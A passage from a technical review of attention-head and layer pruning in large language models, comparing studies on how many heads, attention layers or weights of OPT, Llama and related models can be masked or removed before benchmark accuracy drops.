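| third | 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 and 7 to 10 (80%) |

Suppose a model has 10 heads, and three inputs each need a different pair from heads 1 to 6. The model can run each input with 80% of its heads masked, but an engineer could delete only heads 7 to 10, or 40%, because every other head is needed for one of the inputs. If a fourth input needed heads 7 and 8 and a fifth needed heads 9 and 10, no heads could be deleted, though 80% could still be masked for each input. If all the inputs needed only heads 1 and 2, the other 80% could be deleted. The gap between how many heads can be masked and how many can be deleted depends on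 how much the inputs rely on the same heads.

If a model can lose a fixed set of heads without changing any answer, a researcher can also mask that same set for each input. The largest maskable share is therefore at least as large as the largest deletable share, given the same model, questions and measure. However, being able to mask a given share of heads for each input does not imply that the same share can be deleted.

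Unlike deleting a head, masking it for one input doesn't free memory, because its weights have to stay available for the next input, which may need them.

The OPT-66B experiment falls between the extremes in the example. Bansal and colleagues chose one set of heads for each combination of task and number of solved examples, and used it for every question in that task.

### Two passes through the OPT models

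Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known per-input result in *Deja Vu*, a paper on making large models generate text faster. They tested the 2022 models OPT-30B, OPT-66B and OPT-175B on Wikipedia text from WikiText and on tasks including OpenBookQA.

The researchers ran each input through the model twice. The first pass used the whole model, and they recorded which attention heads and feed-forward neurons produced large outputs. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the widened middle of a feed-forward block, together with its weights. The second pass used only the recorded heads and neurons. The two passes gave similar predictions or performance on all the tasks the researchers tried.

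On average, researchers could mask up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons for a given input, or around 85% of the parameters by their count. The feed-forward blocks hold twice as many parameters as the heads, so masking those shares would mask 90% of the parameters. The 80% and 95% figures are therefore probably closer to best cases than to typical ones.

The 95% figure is the less surprising of the two because OPT's feed-forward blocks set negative numbers to zero, so many neurons contribute nothing to a given token. It cannot be compared with the 20% of feed-forward blocks that Bansal and colleagues removed, because they removed whole blocks rather than individual neurons.

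Liu and colleagues say that their result is "not the same as head pruning". They found that different examples used different parts of the model, so the 80% that one example doesn't use may matter for another. They also object to tuning the removal to a task, as the OPT-66B study did, because a general-purpose model would then need a separate version for every task.

### How much of the 80% survives prediction

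The two-pass test has to run the full model to find out which parts it could have skipped, so it saves no work. To speed up the model, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from a layer's input, which heads and neurons would produce large outputs.

With these predictors, they could mask a smaller share of the heads. When they masked only heads in OPT-175B, they reported no loss at around 50%, and the largest fall on seven zero-shot tasks was about one point, on RTE. They also reported no loss at 50% for OPT-66B, but did not say how much of that was heads and how much was neurons. OPT-66B's score fell from 60.3% to 58.8% on RTE and rose from 39.3% to 42.9% on CB, a difference of two questions out of 56.

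The choice of heads and neurons has to take account of the surrounding text, apparently because a single token doesn't contain enough information to predict which parts of the model will matter. Picking them from each token's initial representation alone, before any layer had mixed in information from other tokens, lowered accuracy even when only half were removed.

A newer system, *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the 70% figure. It also uses trained predictors of output size, and for each input it keeps the same number of heads active in every layer except the first, where all heads stay active. The researchers looked for the smallest share of active heads that kept average zero-shot accuracy stable across nine multiple-choice tasks.

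| Model | Heads left on | Intact average | Masked average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 50% | 53.1% | 52.4% |
| OPT-66B | 30% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 64.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.5% | 72.4% | 71.2% |

Shrestha and colleagues describe the losses as within 1%, but the Llama models lost 1.2 to 1.4 points on average. The losses were also uneven across benchmarks. Llama 2 7B fell from 62.8% to 55.2% on RTE and from 41.8% to 35.6% on MMLU, while none of its other scores moved by more than 2 points.

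OPT-66B ran with 70% of its heads masked in nearly every layer, the same share that Bansal and colleagues removed permanently. It was tested on nine tasks. Eight of these were among the 14 that Bansal and colleagues used, and OPT-66B's score fell on all eight, by 1.3 points on average. The ninth, MMLU, can't reveal a loss because the intact model scored 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The OPT runs also masked feed-forward neurons, so masking heads caused only part of the fall.

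A separate test masked only attention heads and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. When the 30% of heads with the largest outputs were left on in each layer, perplexity rose by 5% in OPT-66B and by 37.4% in OPT-6.7B. This is good evidence that model size matters within one family, at least for per-input masking. The difference may simply be due to the number of heads left on, which is about 22 per layer in OPT-66B and about 10 in OPT-6.7B.

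Size can't be the only factor, though. Llama 3.1 70B is slightly larger than OPT-66B, yet it needed 62.5% of its heads. Its heads share keys and values in groups. Shrestha and colleagues masked whole groups at a time, and they suggest this contributed to the faster loss of accuracy.

### Finding heads with almost no output

Liu and Shrestha kept the heads with the largest outputs. *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for heads that do almost nothing on a particular input and sets their outputs to zero. The first version covers six models. A later version extends the test to 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and compares 12 scores for deciding whether a head is inactive.

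Some of the scores use only the attention pattern. Like the ranking by Sok and colleagues, they look for heads that attend mostly to an uninformative token, called an attention sink. The simplest score averages a head's attention to the first token over the N positions in the text, and the head counts as inactive if

(1/N) Σ attention from position i to the first token > τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. The score that worked best ignores where the head attends and measures how large its output is. For each head it takes the average length of the output vector over all positions, and divides by the average for all heads in the same layer. The head counts as inactive if

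average output length of the head / average output length in its layer < τ

With τ at 0.1, for example, a head is inactive if its output is less than a tenth of the typical length for its layer.

Scoring heads by output size has two advantages over scoring them by attention pattern. The output score directly measures what zeroing the head would remove, and it accounts for the size of the values, which the attention score leaves out. A head's output is a weighted average of values, so heavy attention to one token produces a small output only if that token's value is small.

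The other advantage of scoring heads by output size is that it doesn't depend on where a model's attention sinks are. Llama-3.1-8B mostly uses the first token as its sink, Qwen2.5-7B uses the second, and OLMo-2-7B divides its attention between two. A score based only on attention to the first token misses many idle heads in Qwen and OLMo. In the first version of their paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 16.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's heads by output size while keeping average accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks within 1% of the original, but only 2.1% by first-token attention. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 19.6% and 19.1%.

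They also zeroed heads at random for every input, a control the OPT-66B study lacks. Choosing heads by output size generally preserved accuracy better than choosing them at random, so this method does identify heads that matter less.

In the later version, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's with over 12% of heads zeroed on MMLU, 21% on PIQA and 14% on WinoGrande. These percentages are averages over questions, since the number of inactive heads varies by input.

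Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set their thresholds to switch off at most about 30% of heads, so they didn't measure accuracy at 70%. The models often reached the 1% limit before 30%, so this method starts to reduce their accuracy well before 70%. But the results don't show whether accuracy at 70% would be 3 points lower or close to guessing.

### Written answers

The first version of the paper also tested three models on the GSM8K maths problems. Within the same 1% limit, 26.8% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 19.9% in Qwen2.5-7B could be zeroed, more than on the multiple-choice tasks. In OLMo-2-7B the figure was 16.0%, slightly less than the 17.5% on multiple choice.

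Permanent removal affected written answers differently. When Sok and colleagues deleted 12.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its GSM8K score fell by 4.6 points. The selection rules were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a model needs different heads at different points in a solution, and a fixed deletion has to suit all of them. The later version of the paper reports only multiple-choice tests and warns that one wrongly zeroed head can ruin the rest of a generated text.

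### How often the same heads are idle

Using one threshold throughout, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues counted how many of the 14,042 MMLU test questions each head was inactive on. This is the same count as in the invented ten-head example, but with real heads.

| Model | Total heads | Inactive on every question | Inactive on 95% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 1 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0 | 46 |
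| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 1 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 1 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 12 | 36 |

At that threshold, about 14% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads were inactive on an average question. But no head was inactive on every question, and only 46 heads (4.5%) were inactive on 95% of them.

That rule is too strict for finding every head a model can lose, because a head with a sizeable output may still be unnecessary. For example, it could add the same thing on every input or duplicate another head. The counts show that the set of idle heads changes a lot between inputs, but some of the other heads may be unnecessary too.

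Across 10,000 educational web pages, Llama-3.1-8B had more inactive heads on ordinary prose than on text full of code, mathematics, links or citations. This contradicts the paper's suggested explanation, that fluent English keeps more heads active. A simple measure combining the density of letters with how English the text looks explained 35.8% of the variation in inactive heads. The 14 tasks used for OPT-66B are nearly all plain English questions and passages, so a model trimmed on them might do worse on code, though nobody tested this in OPT-66B.

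### What this implies for the fixed 70%

Removing a fixed 70% of OPT-66B's heads could work only if no question needed more than 30% of them. The two-pass result of 80% is therefore consistent with the finding by Bansal and colleagues, but it doesn't confirm it, since every question could have needed a different 20%.

Together, the two figures would imply that questions in the same task depend on many of the same heads. If each question needs 20% of the heads, and a fixed 30% contains every head that any question needs, then any two questions share at least 10% of all the heads, which is half of what each one uses. Two sets of 20% chosen at random would share only 4% on average.

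Perhaps no particular 20% of the heads is necessary. A model that answers a question well using the heads with the largest outputs might do equally well using a different set from the fixed 30%. Liu and colleagues tried only one set per input, so their test can't distinguish between these possibilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads that were idle on one MMLU question were often active on another, which is a further reason for caution, but that result comes from a much smaller model and a much looser definition of which heads are needed.

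The numbers in the four studies are hard to set against each other for several reasons.

| | Bansal and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT-66B | OPT-30B, 66B, 175B | OPT, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, 6.7B to 70B | Llama, OLMo, Qwen, 0.5B to 14B |
| Heads chosen for | each task and prompt type | each input | each input | each input |
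| Heads kept | high gradient score | large output | large predicted output | output not far below the layer's average |
| Feed-forward blocks | intact in the heads-only test | up to 95% of neurons masked | some neurons masked in OPT only | intact |
| Accepted loss | little change in average accuracy | "similar" performance | about 1 point on average | 1% of original accuracy |
| Share of heads off | about 70% | up to 80% | 70% in OPT-66B, 37.5% to 50% in the others | 12% to 21%, tested to about 30% |

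The tolerance alone could explain much of the gap between 12% and 70%, because a curve that loses 1% early may then stay nearly flat for a long way. Model size probably explains some of it too, since OPT-6.7B did much worse than OPT-66B. The selection rule could widen or narrow the gap. Removing the heads with the smallest outputs disturbs later layers least, which should help, but a small output can still carry information that decides the answer, and only the gradient score takes that into account.

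Scores for the same model also vary between papers. The intact OPT-66B scored 42.6% on zero-shot OpenBookQA in tests by Liu and colleagues and 30.4% in tests by Shrestha and colleagues, a far bigger difference than any loss from masking that either group reported for it.

Counting the heads that stay off for every question in a task would link per-input removal to permanent removal more directly. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this when they ran several inputs together and counted the heads that stayed off for all of them. The number of heads in use grew more slowly than the number of inputs, which they take as a sign that some heads serve many inputs and others only a few. Permanent removal needs this pattern, but they counted over batches of inputs rather than a whole task.

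## Removing whole attention layers or individual weights

Researchers have also removed parts larger and smaller than a head. Deleting the attention step from a layer removes all of that layer's heads. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, and usually leaves every head in place with fewer nonzero weights. Neither method measures how many heads a model needs, but the studies that removed attention layers tested a newer model about the size of OPT-66B, and the head-removal studies did not.

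### Dropping a third of the attention layers from Llama 2

In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) removed the attention steps, the feed-forward blocks or both from the last layers of Llama 2 7B and 13B without retraining. The table shows accuracy for the 13B model after they did this to about the last third of its layers.

| Removed from the last third | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
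|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 59.6% | 82.1% | 55.4% | 36.9% | 58.5% |
| attention steps | 55.6% | 80.1% | 51.3% | 40.1% | 56.8% |
| feed-forward blocks | 41.6% | 56.9% | 53.4% | 40.7% | 48.2% |
| whole layers | 37.8% | 46.8% | 51.8% | 45.3% | 45.4% |

Removing the attention steps caused an average drop of 1.7 points, which the abstract gives as 1.8%. Removing the feed-forward blocks caused a drop of 10.3 points. The paper's text gives this drop as 13.1%, but that is the figure for removing whole layers.

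The average understates the damage because TruthfulQA scores rose whenever something was removed. Its questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions, and a model that predicts ordinary text less well may be less likely to give those answers. On the other three tests, removing attention lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, and removing feed-forward blocks lowered them by 15.1.

Removing attention layers does less damage than removing feed-forward blocks. This matches the pattern in OPT-66B, which could lose a far larger share of its heads than of its feed-forward blocks. Bansal and colleagues ranked heads and blocks by different methods, but Tyukin and colleagues used one rule for both and still found a large gap. A feed-forward block in Llama 2 has about twice as many weights as the attention layer beside it, but removing feed-forward blocks still caused two to three times as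 much performance loss per weight.

However, the rule probably made removing attention look less harmful compared with removing feed-forward blocks. In OPT-66B, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the important feed-forward blocks were mostly in the second half. If Llama 2 is similar, attention matters least in the last third of its layers, while feed-forward blocks matter a lot there. MMLU was also an exception, since removing attention hurt both the 7B and the 13B model slightly more than removing feed-forward blocks did.

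Tyukin and colleagues also tried keeping the last layer intact and removing the same share from the layers before it. For attention, this made no difference to the 13B model's average. For feed-forward blocks, the average fell from 48.2% to 38.1%, and MMLU fell from 53.4% to 20.4%, which is below chance. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that the last block had to process input that the earlier removals had distorted.

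### Attention to earlier tokens in the upper layers

The simplest explanation for why late attention layers can be removed is that the model has already collected what it needs from earlier tokens. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this in four 32-layer models with 6 or 7 billion parameters by interfering with the representations of all tokens except the current one, starting from a chosen layer.

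In one experiment, the models answered questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?". When the researchers replaced the representation of "Italy" with that of "France" in the lower layers, the models answered "Paris". When the researchers made the swap in the top third of layers, the models still answered "Rome", apparently because earlier layers had already used the country name.

Replacing the earlier tokens' representations with random vectors of the same length also did little harm on this task, as long as this was done only in roughly the top 30% of layers. Freezing the original representations instead, so that every later layer saw the same copy, did little harm in the top half. This agrees with the translation experiments by Sia and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B no longer needed to attend to the prompt's examples from layer 14 onwards.

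The test closest to head removal skipped attention entirely from a chosen layer upwards. On the capitals task, the models tolerated this when the skipping started at around layer 20 to 25 or later. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, Llama 2 7B tolerated it from layer 27, but Mistral-7B did not match its normal score under any interference until the last couple of layers.

Results were different for arithmetic, which was tested by giving Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, sums of two or three single-digit numbers. Freezing the earlier tokens in the upper half of the layers barely hurt accuracy, but skipping attention there reduced it to chance. The upper layers seem to have still needed to fetch the digits, even though the digits' representations no longer needed updating. The 14 tasks used for OPT-66B included no arithmetic of this kind, so a model could lose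 its upper attention layers, pass all 14 and be unable to add.

### Replacing attention layers in Llama-3.1-70B

Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, tested larger cuts on Llama-3.1-70B. They either deleted an attention layer or replaced it with a linear map from each token's own representation x to an estimate of the layer's output y:

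y ≈ Wx + b, with W = C_yx · C_xx⁻¹ and b = mean(y) − W · mean(x)

Here C_xx is the covariance of the inputs and C_yx is the covariance between outputs and inputs, both measured on 256 samples of general web text. This is ordinary linear regression. The map handles each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. Mean ablation is the special case where W is zero and only the average is left.

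To choose layers for replacement, they measured how well a linear map could predict the representation after the attention step from the one before it. They replaced the layers with the smallest estimated error first. To choose layers for deletion, they used an earlier method that picks the layers that change the direction of the representation least.

The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, seven of which were also among the 14 used for OPT-66B. The 70B model and its baseline were compressed to 4 bits per weight.

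| Model | Attention layers removed | Heads in those layers | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after linear replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (intact 70.2%) | 8 of 32 (25%) | 256 | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 384 | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 (50%) | 512 | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (intact 76.0%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 2,048 | 75.7% | 76.0% |
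| Llama-3.1-70B | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3,072 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 3,456 | 48.3% | 65.4% |

Deleting 32 attention layers is the same as removing 2,048 heads with zero ablation. Llama-3.1-70B can therefore lose at least 40% of its heads with almost no drop in performance on these tests. This is probably the best evidence that the OPT-66B finding is not specific to OPT. The Llama experiment was stricter in one respect, because it used a single set of deleted layers, chosen without looking at any test questions, for all eight tests, whereas Bansal and colleagues chose a new set of heads for each task.

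The 40% is a lower bound, since the other 48 layers probably contain unnecessary heads too. Removing 60% of Llama-3.1-70B's attention layers lowered its score by 5.6 points, and removing 67.5% lowered it by 27.7 points, whereas OPT-66B's average barely changed until about 70% of its heads were gone. Deleting whole layers is a cruder way to choose heads, so this difference doesn't show that Llama-3.1-70B depends on more of its heads than OPT-66B does.

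The first 32 layers deleted were layers 41 to 72, counting from 1, an unbroken stretch in the upper half of the model. The first 32 for linear replacement were nearly the same, layers 43 to 73 plus the last one. Once either method had removed 48 layers, these included every layer from 39 to 80 and six lower ones. The steep fall comes soon after that, when six more lower layers are removed.

Model size seems to matter. Llama-3.1-8B lost 15 points when Erdogan and colleagues deleted half of its attention layers, while the 70B model lost fewer than 6 with 60% deleted. This is more direct evidence about heads than the Qwen3 trend because they removed only attention and compared two models of the same generation, although the larger one was also compressed.

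In the last row of the table, the model scored 48.3% with 54 layers deleted, and linear maps brought it back to 65.4%, recovering about three fifths of the lost accuracy. The maps can't have restored any communication between tokens, so much of the damage must have come from losing something predictable from each token's own representation. This matters for the choice between zero and mean ablation, because zero ablation may have added to OPT-66B's decline beyond 70% in the same way.

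The main tests did not include written answers. The paper gives one example, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a related model, is given a math word problem. It gave the correct answer, 35, with 8 attention layers deleted, answered 26 with 12 deleted, and produced broken sentences with 16 deleted. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern in the head-removal studies.

### Removing whole layers and retraining lightly

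Deleting a whole layer removes its feed-forward block along with its heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting eight attention steps lowered the average score by 0.4 points, while deleting eight whole layers lowered it from 70.2% to 40.2%. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) could delete many more layers without such a large drop when they removed a block of neighbouring layers and then retrained the model a little.

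They chose the block by comparing the representation that enters it, x, with the one that leaves it, x′, at the last token of a text:

d = (1/π) · arccos( x · x′ / (|x| |x′|) )

The distance is zero if the two point in the same direction. To remove a given number of layers, they cut the block of that length with the smallest distance and connected the layers on either side. They then kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of general web text, far fewer than the trillions of tokens Llama 2 was first trained on.

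Llama-2-70B kept most of its accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ until between 40% and 50% of its 80 layers were removed, and then its accuracy fell abruptly to chance. Accuracy on MMLU collapsed when about 45% to 55% of layers were removed from the Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models, all from 2023. Larger Llama 2 models tolerated layer removal better than smaller ones.

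Retraining raised multiple-choice accuracy only modestly and moved the collapse to slightly larger cuts. It helped much more with predicting ordinary text. Without retraining, the model's predictions became no better than guessing at about the point where accuracy collapsed, whereas a retrained model's loss rose slowly and steadily up to at least 80% of layers removed. A retrained model could therefore predict web text fairly well and still answer MMLU questions at random. Llama-3.1-8B had shown the opposite after head removal, when its perplexity worsened a lot but its accuracy held up.

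Retraining also makes the result harder to interpret. If a trimmed model recovers, the removed layers may have been unnecessary, or the remaining ones may have learned to compensate for them. Gromov and colleagues argue that retraining only repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut. As evidence, they tested a simpler rule that removes the deepest layers except the last. This rule did badly without retraining but nearly matched the similarity rule with it. Their argument is fairly persuasive, because a small amount of web text is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to exam questions.

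*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) ran similar experiments on Llama-3-8B, comparing its own task-specific method of choosing layers with choosing them by similarity. After 25% of the model was removed and the model was retrained, the two methods did about equally well. At 50%, the task-specific method did consistently better. So the choice of layers seems to matter little for small cuts and more for large ones. But the study retrained on each benchmark's training questions, which could have taught the model the task again.

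Scores on some tests fell as soon as any layers were removed. Llama-2-70B got steadily worse on GSM8K and HellaSwag. The need to write long answers can't fully explain this, because HellaSwag is multiple-choice. Scores on MMLU with written-out reasoning held up about as well as on ordinary MMLU, though the intact model scored only about 43% with written-out reasoning and 69% when it answered directly. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

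Llama 2 13B showed a similar contrast without any retraining. Removing the last third of its layers lowered its score by 35 points on HellaSwag and by fewer than 4 on MMLU. Removing only the attention steps from those layers lowered the HellaSwag score by 2 points, while removing only the feed-forward blocks lowered it by 25. The sensitivity that Gromov and colleagues found on HellaSwag is therefore probably mostly due to feed-forward blocks and is weak evidence about heads.

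### Pruning individual weights

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) set individual weights to zero in six models: OPT-13B and OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B, and two versions of Pythia-12B. The share of weights set to zero is called sparsity.

They used two algorithms, SparseGPT and Wanda. Both run a small set of texts through the model and choose weights to remove so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. SparseGPT then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, while Wanda leaves them unchanged. Neither algorithm trains the model further.

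The benchmarks test separately what a model remembers from training and what it can work out from the prompt. The models generated their answers, and only exact matches counted as correct. For each benchmark, the table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5%, in relative terms, of the unpruned models' accuracy. The averages cover the four OPT and LLaMA models, pruned with SparseGPT.

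| What the model has to do | Benchmark | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| recall a fact | TriviaQA | 30% |
| recall a fact | WebQuestions | 40% |
| find the answer in a supplied text | TriviaQA, shorter texts | 50% |
| find the answer in a supplied text | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| follow a text that contradicts a known fact | DisentQA | 70% |
| learn a rule from 32 examples | linear classifier | 60% |
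| learn a rule from 32 examples | small neural network | 60% |
| learn a rule from 32 examples | decision tree | 70% |

For the last three, each example was a list of four whole numbers from −10 to 10 with a label set by a randomly generated rule. The model could not have seen these rules in training, so its score depends on the examples.

The contrast held in several checks, but the sparsity limits changed. With Wanda, they were 30% for recalling TriviaQA facts and 50% for the linear classifier. With SparseGPT on Pythia, they were 20% and 50%. The commonly quoted 60 to 70% therefore depends partly on SparseGPT's adjustment of the remaining weights, a step the OPT-66B experiment did not include. To test whether the rules were too easy, Jin and colleagues lengthened the lists to eight numbers, and performance on the classifier task still held up at 80% sparsity. With 16 numbers, even the intact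 models were close to guessing.

Smaller models that had never been pruned showed the same pattern. OPT-13B was more than 5% less accurate than OPT-30B at recalling facts, but even OPT-6.7B was within 5% of OPT-30B's accuracy when the prompt contained the relevant text.

The OPT-66B result fits this fairly well. Removing 70% of its heads removed only about 23% of its parameters, less than the 30% at which fact recall began to suffer, and left the feed-forward blocks intact. In LLaMA-13B, Jin and colleagues pruned either attention or feed-forward weights. Pruning equal shares of each did about equal damage on the linear classifier, but on TriviaQA, pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights. Feed-forward blocks therefore mattered more for facts but not for learning from examples, so the large gap between heads and feed-forward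 blocks in OPT-66B may come partly from tasks that need stored knowledge.

Heads are still involved in memory, though, since GPT-2-XL and Pythia recited much less training text after losing some of theirs.

### Whether facts or reasoning suffer first

Jin and colleagues found that pruning weights damaged recall of stored facts first, while Gromov and colleagues found that removing layers hurt reasoning but preserved accuracy on knowledge questions. Weight pruning thins every layer, including the early and middle ones, whereas layer removal mostly left the early layers intact. Gromov and colleagues think those early layers store much of the knowledge, which may explain the different results.

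The tests also differ, because MMLU lists the possible answers while TriviaQA requires the model to produce the exact one. A damaged model may still recognise a fact that it can no longer produce. Removing heads from Gemma2-9B lowered its TriviaQA score but not its multiple-choice average, which hints at this. A clean test would ask the same trimmed model about the same facts in both formats.

### What each unit of removal can show about heads

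| Unit removed | If removal is harmless | If removal is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| single weights | the model can run with thinner matrices, perhaps with every head still in use | some of those weights mattered, in heads or in feed-forward blocks |
| one head | the model can do without that head while the others are present | that head mattered, or the others depended on its constant output |
| an attention layer | the model can lose all of that layer's heads together | at least one head in it mattered, and the rest may not have |
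| a whole layer | the model can lose the layer's heads and feed-forward block together | the damage may have nothing to do with heads |

Removing an attention layer removes all its heads, and removing a head removes all its weights. For the same model, test and tolerance, the largest removable share of heads is therefore at least as large as that of attention layers, and the largest removable share of attention weights is at least as large as that of heads. This means that results from removing attention layers can give a lower bound for heads, such as the 40% for Llama-3.1-70B, but results from removing individual weights cannot.

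Deleting a layer can be harmless even when some of its heads matter. Suppose one head adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" and another in the same layer subtracts 3. Deleting the layer changes nothing, but deleting either head alone would change many answers. The heads may also matter on tasks outside the test, as happened with arithmetic in Llemma-7B. Conversely, a layer can be essential because of a single head out of 64, and deleting the whole layer would not show that the other 63 were unnecessary.

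Removing individual weights has the reverse problem, because the share of weights removed doesn't show how many whole heads could be removed. At 60% sparsity, a head might keep 40% of its weights and still produce nearly the same output, because SparseGPT and Wanda choose which weights to remove with the aim of preserving the output. Removing that whole head could still harm the model. Sparsity would also be 60% if pruning had emptied 60% of the heads completely and left the others untouched.

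The obvious next experiment for Llama-3.1-70B is to delete the 32 removable attention layers and then rank the remaining 3,072 heads individually. If more than half of those heads could also be removed, the model would at least match OPT-66B, which can lose 70% of its heads.

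## Explanations for why so many heads could be removed

OPT-66B kept its multiple-choice scores after 70% of its attention heads were removed, and Llama-3.1-70B kept its scores after 40% were removed. There are several possible explanations: OPT-66B may have had too little training, the tests may have required only a few heads, many heads may have been adding almost nothing to the model's internal state, other components may have compensated for the missing heads, or OPT may be an unusual family of models. More than one of these could be true. Experiments could help distinguish between them, but nobody seems to have run those experiments on OPT-66B.

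### Too little training data

Bansal and colleagues say their results indicate that large language models may be undertrained. On this view, heads become useful only gradually during training, so a model whose training ends early still has many heads that are not useful. The researchers propose extra training objectives that would produce more and stronger induction heads, and instruction tuning on many tasks at once.

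The usual measure is the number of training tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For OPT, Zhang and colleagues report a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens and a learning-rate schedule that runs over 300 billion. They don't say how many tokens OPT-66B processed, so its ratio could be calculated from either figure. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), citing Meta, says Llama 3 was "reportedly" trained on 15 trillion tokens.

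| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 180 billion (corpus) or 300 billion (schedule) | 2.7 or 4.5 |
| Chinchilla (70B) | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion (second-hand) | 214 |

OPT-66B was therefore trained on between 14% and 23% of the text that Chinchilla's ratio would give a model of its size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that models like theirs may have been undertrained and might improve with more data.

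However, a low ratio does not show that a model has unused heads. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. If a model falls below that ratio, its developers could have used the same computation to train a smaller, better model on more text, even if every head in the larger model was useful.

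If undertraining is the reason, models trained on more tokens per parameter should have a smaller share of removable heads. When heads were masked separately for each input, Llama-3.1-70B needed 62.5% of its heads and OPT-66B only 30%, as expected. But removing all the heads in 40% of Llama-3.1-70B's layers barely reduced its accuracy, even though its predecessor, Llama 3 70B, was trained on roughly 50 to 80 times as many tokens per parameter as OPT-66B. Undertraining therefore can't fully explain OPT-66B's spare heads unless Llama's have a different cause.

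Comparing the two families can't isolate the effect of training length, because they also differ in their training text, activation functions and whether heads share keys and values. Comparing sizes within a family can't isolate it either if the developers trained every size on the same text, because the smaller models then had more training per parameter. Zhang and colleagues describe one corpus and one 300-billion-token schedule for the OPT series, so OPT-6.7B had about 27 to 45 tokens per parameter, ten times as many as OPT-66B. OPT-6.7B's performance fell more when Shrestha and colleagues masked 70% of its heads, but that could be because it is smaller or because it had more training per parameter.

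A clean test would be to train several copies of one model on different amounts of text, then rank and remove heads from each. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) describes a suitable kind of series, with models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, even its shortest runs used more text per parameter than OPT-66B's training did, and its largest model is about a tenth of OPT-66B's size. Pythia's saved checkpoints would allow a similar test with less compute, since they are snapshots of the same model at different points in training.

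Instruction tuning looks less promising as a remedy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Llama, OLMo and Qwen models before and after fine-tuning in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, the later version of their study of idle heads. They found little or no change in how the heads behaved. They measured activity, not importance, so fine-tuning could still change which heads matter.

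### Tests that need few heads

In most of the 14 tasks, a model chooses between given answers to short English questions. Even a well-trained model may need only a small part of its network for that. If so, the share of heads that can be removed reflects the tests more than the model, and the same trimmed model should do badly on other tasks.

Much of the evidence from other models fits this explanation. After losing a seventh of its heads, Gemma2-9B kept its average score on multiple-choice tests but solved fewer than half as many maths problems. Pruned GPT-2 and Pythia models reproduced far less of their training text. Pruned OPT and LLaMA models lost the ability to recall facts before they lost the ability to use text supplied to them. On a task where the intact model already scores close to chance, removing even an important head may not noticeably lower the score.

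The OPT-66B rankings also suggest that two tasks need more heads than one. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD and COPA overlapped by 71%, so a model that kept both sets would keep about 39% of its heads. Adding other tasks would raise that share unless their important heads were already in the set. Some heads in the top 30% may not be essential, so 39% is an upper estimate for this pair.

Easy tests probably don't fully explain why so many heads could be removed. GPT-2-XL predicted Wikipedia text slightly better after losing 61% of its heads, and predicting running text is a much broader test than answering one type of question. However, the researchers had used similar text to choose which heads to remove.

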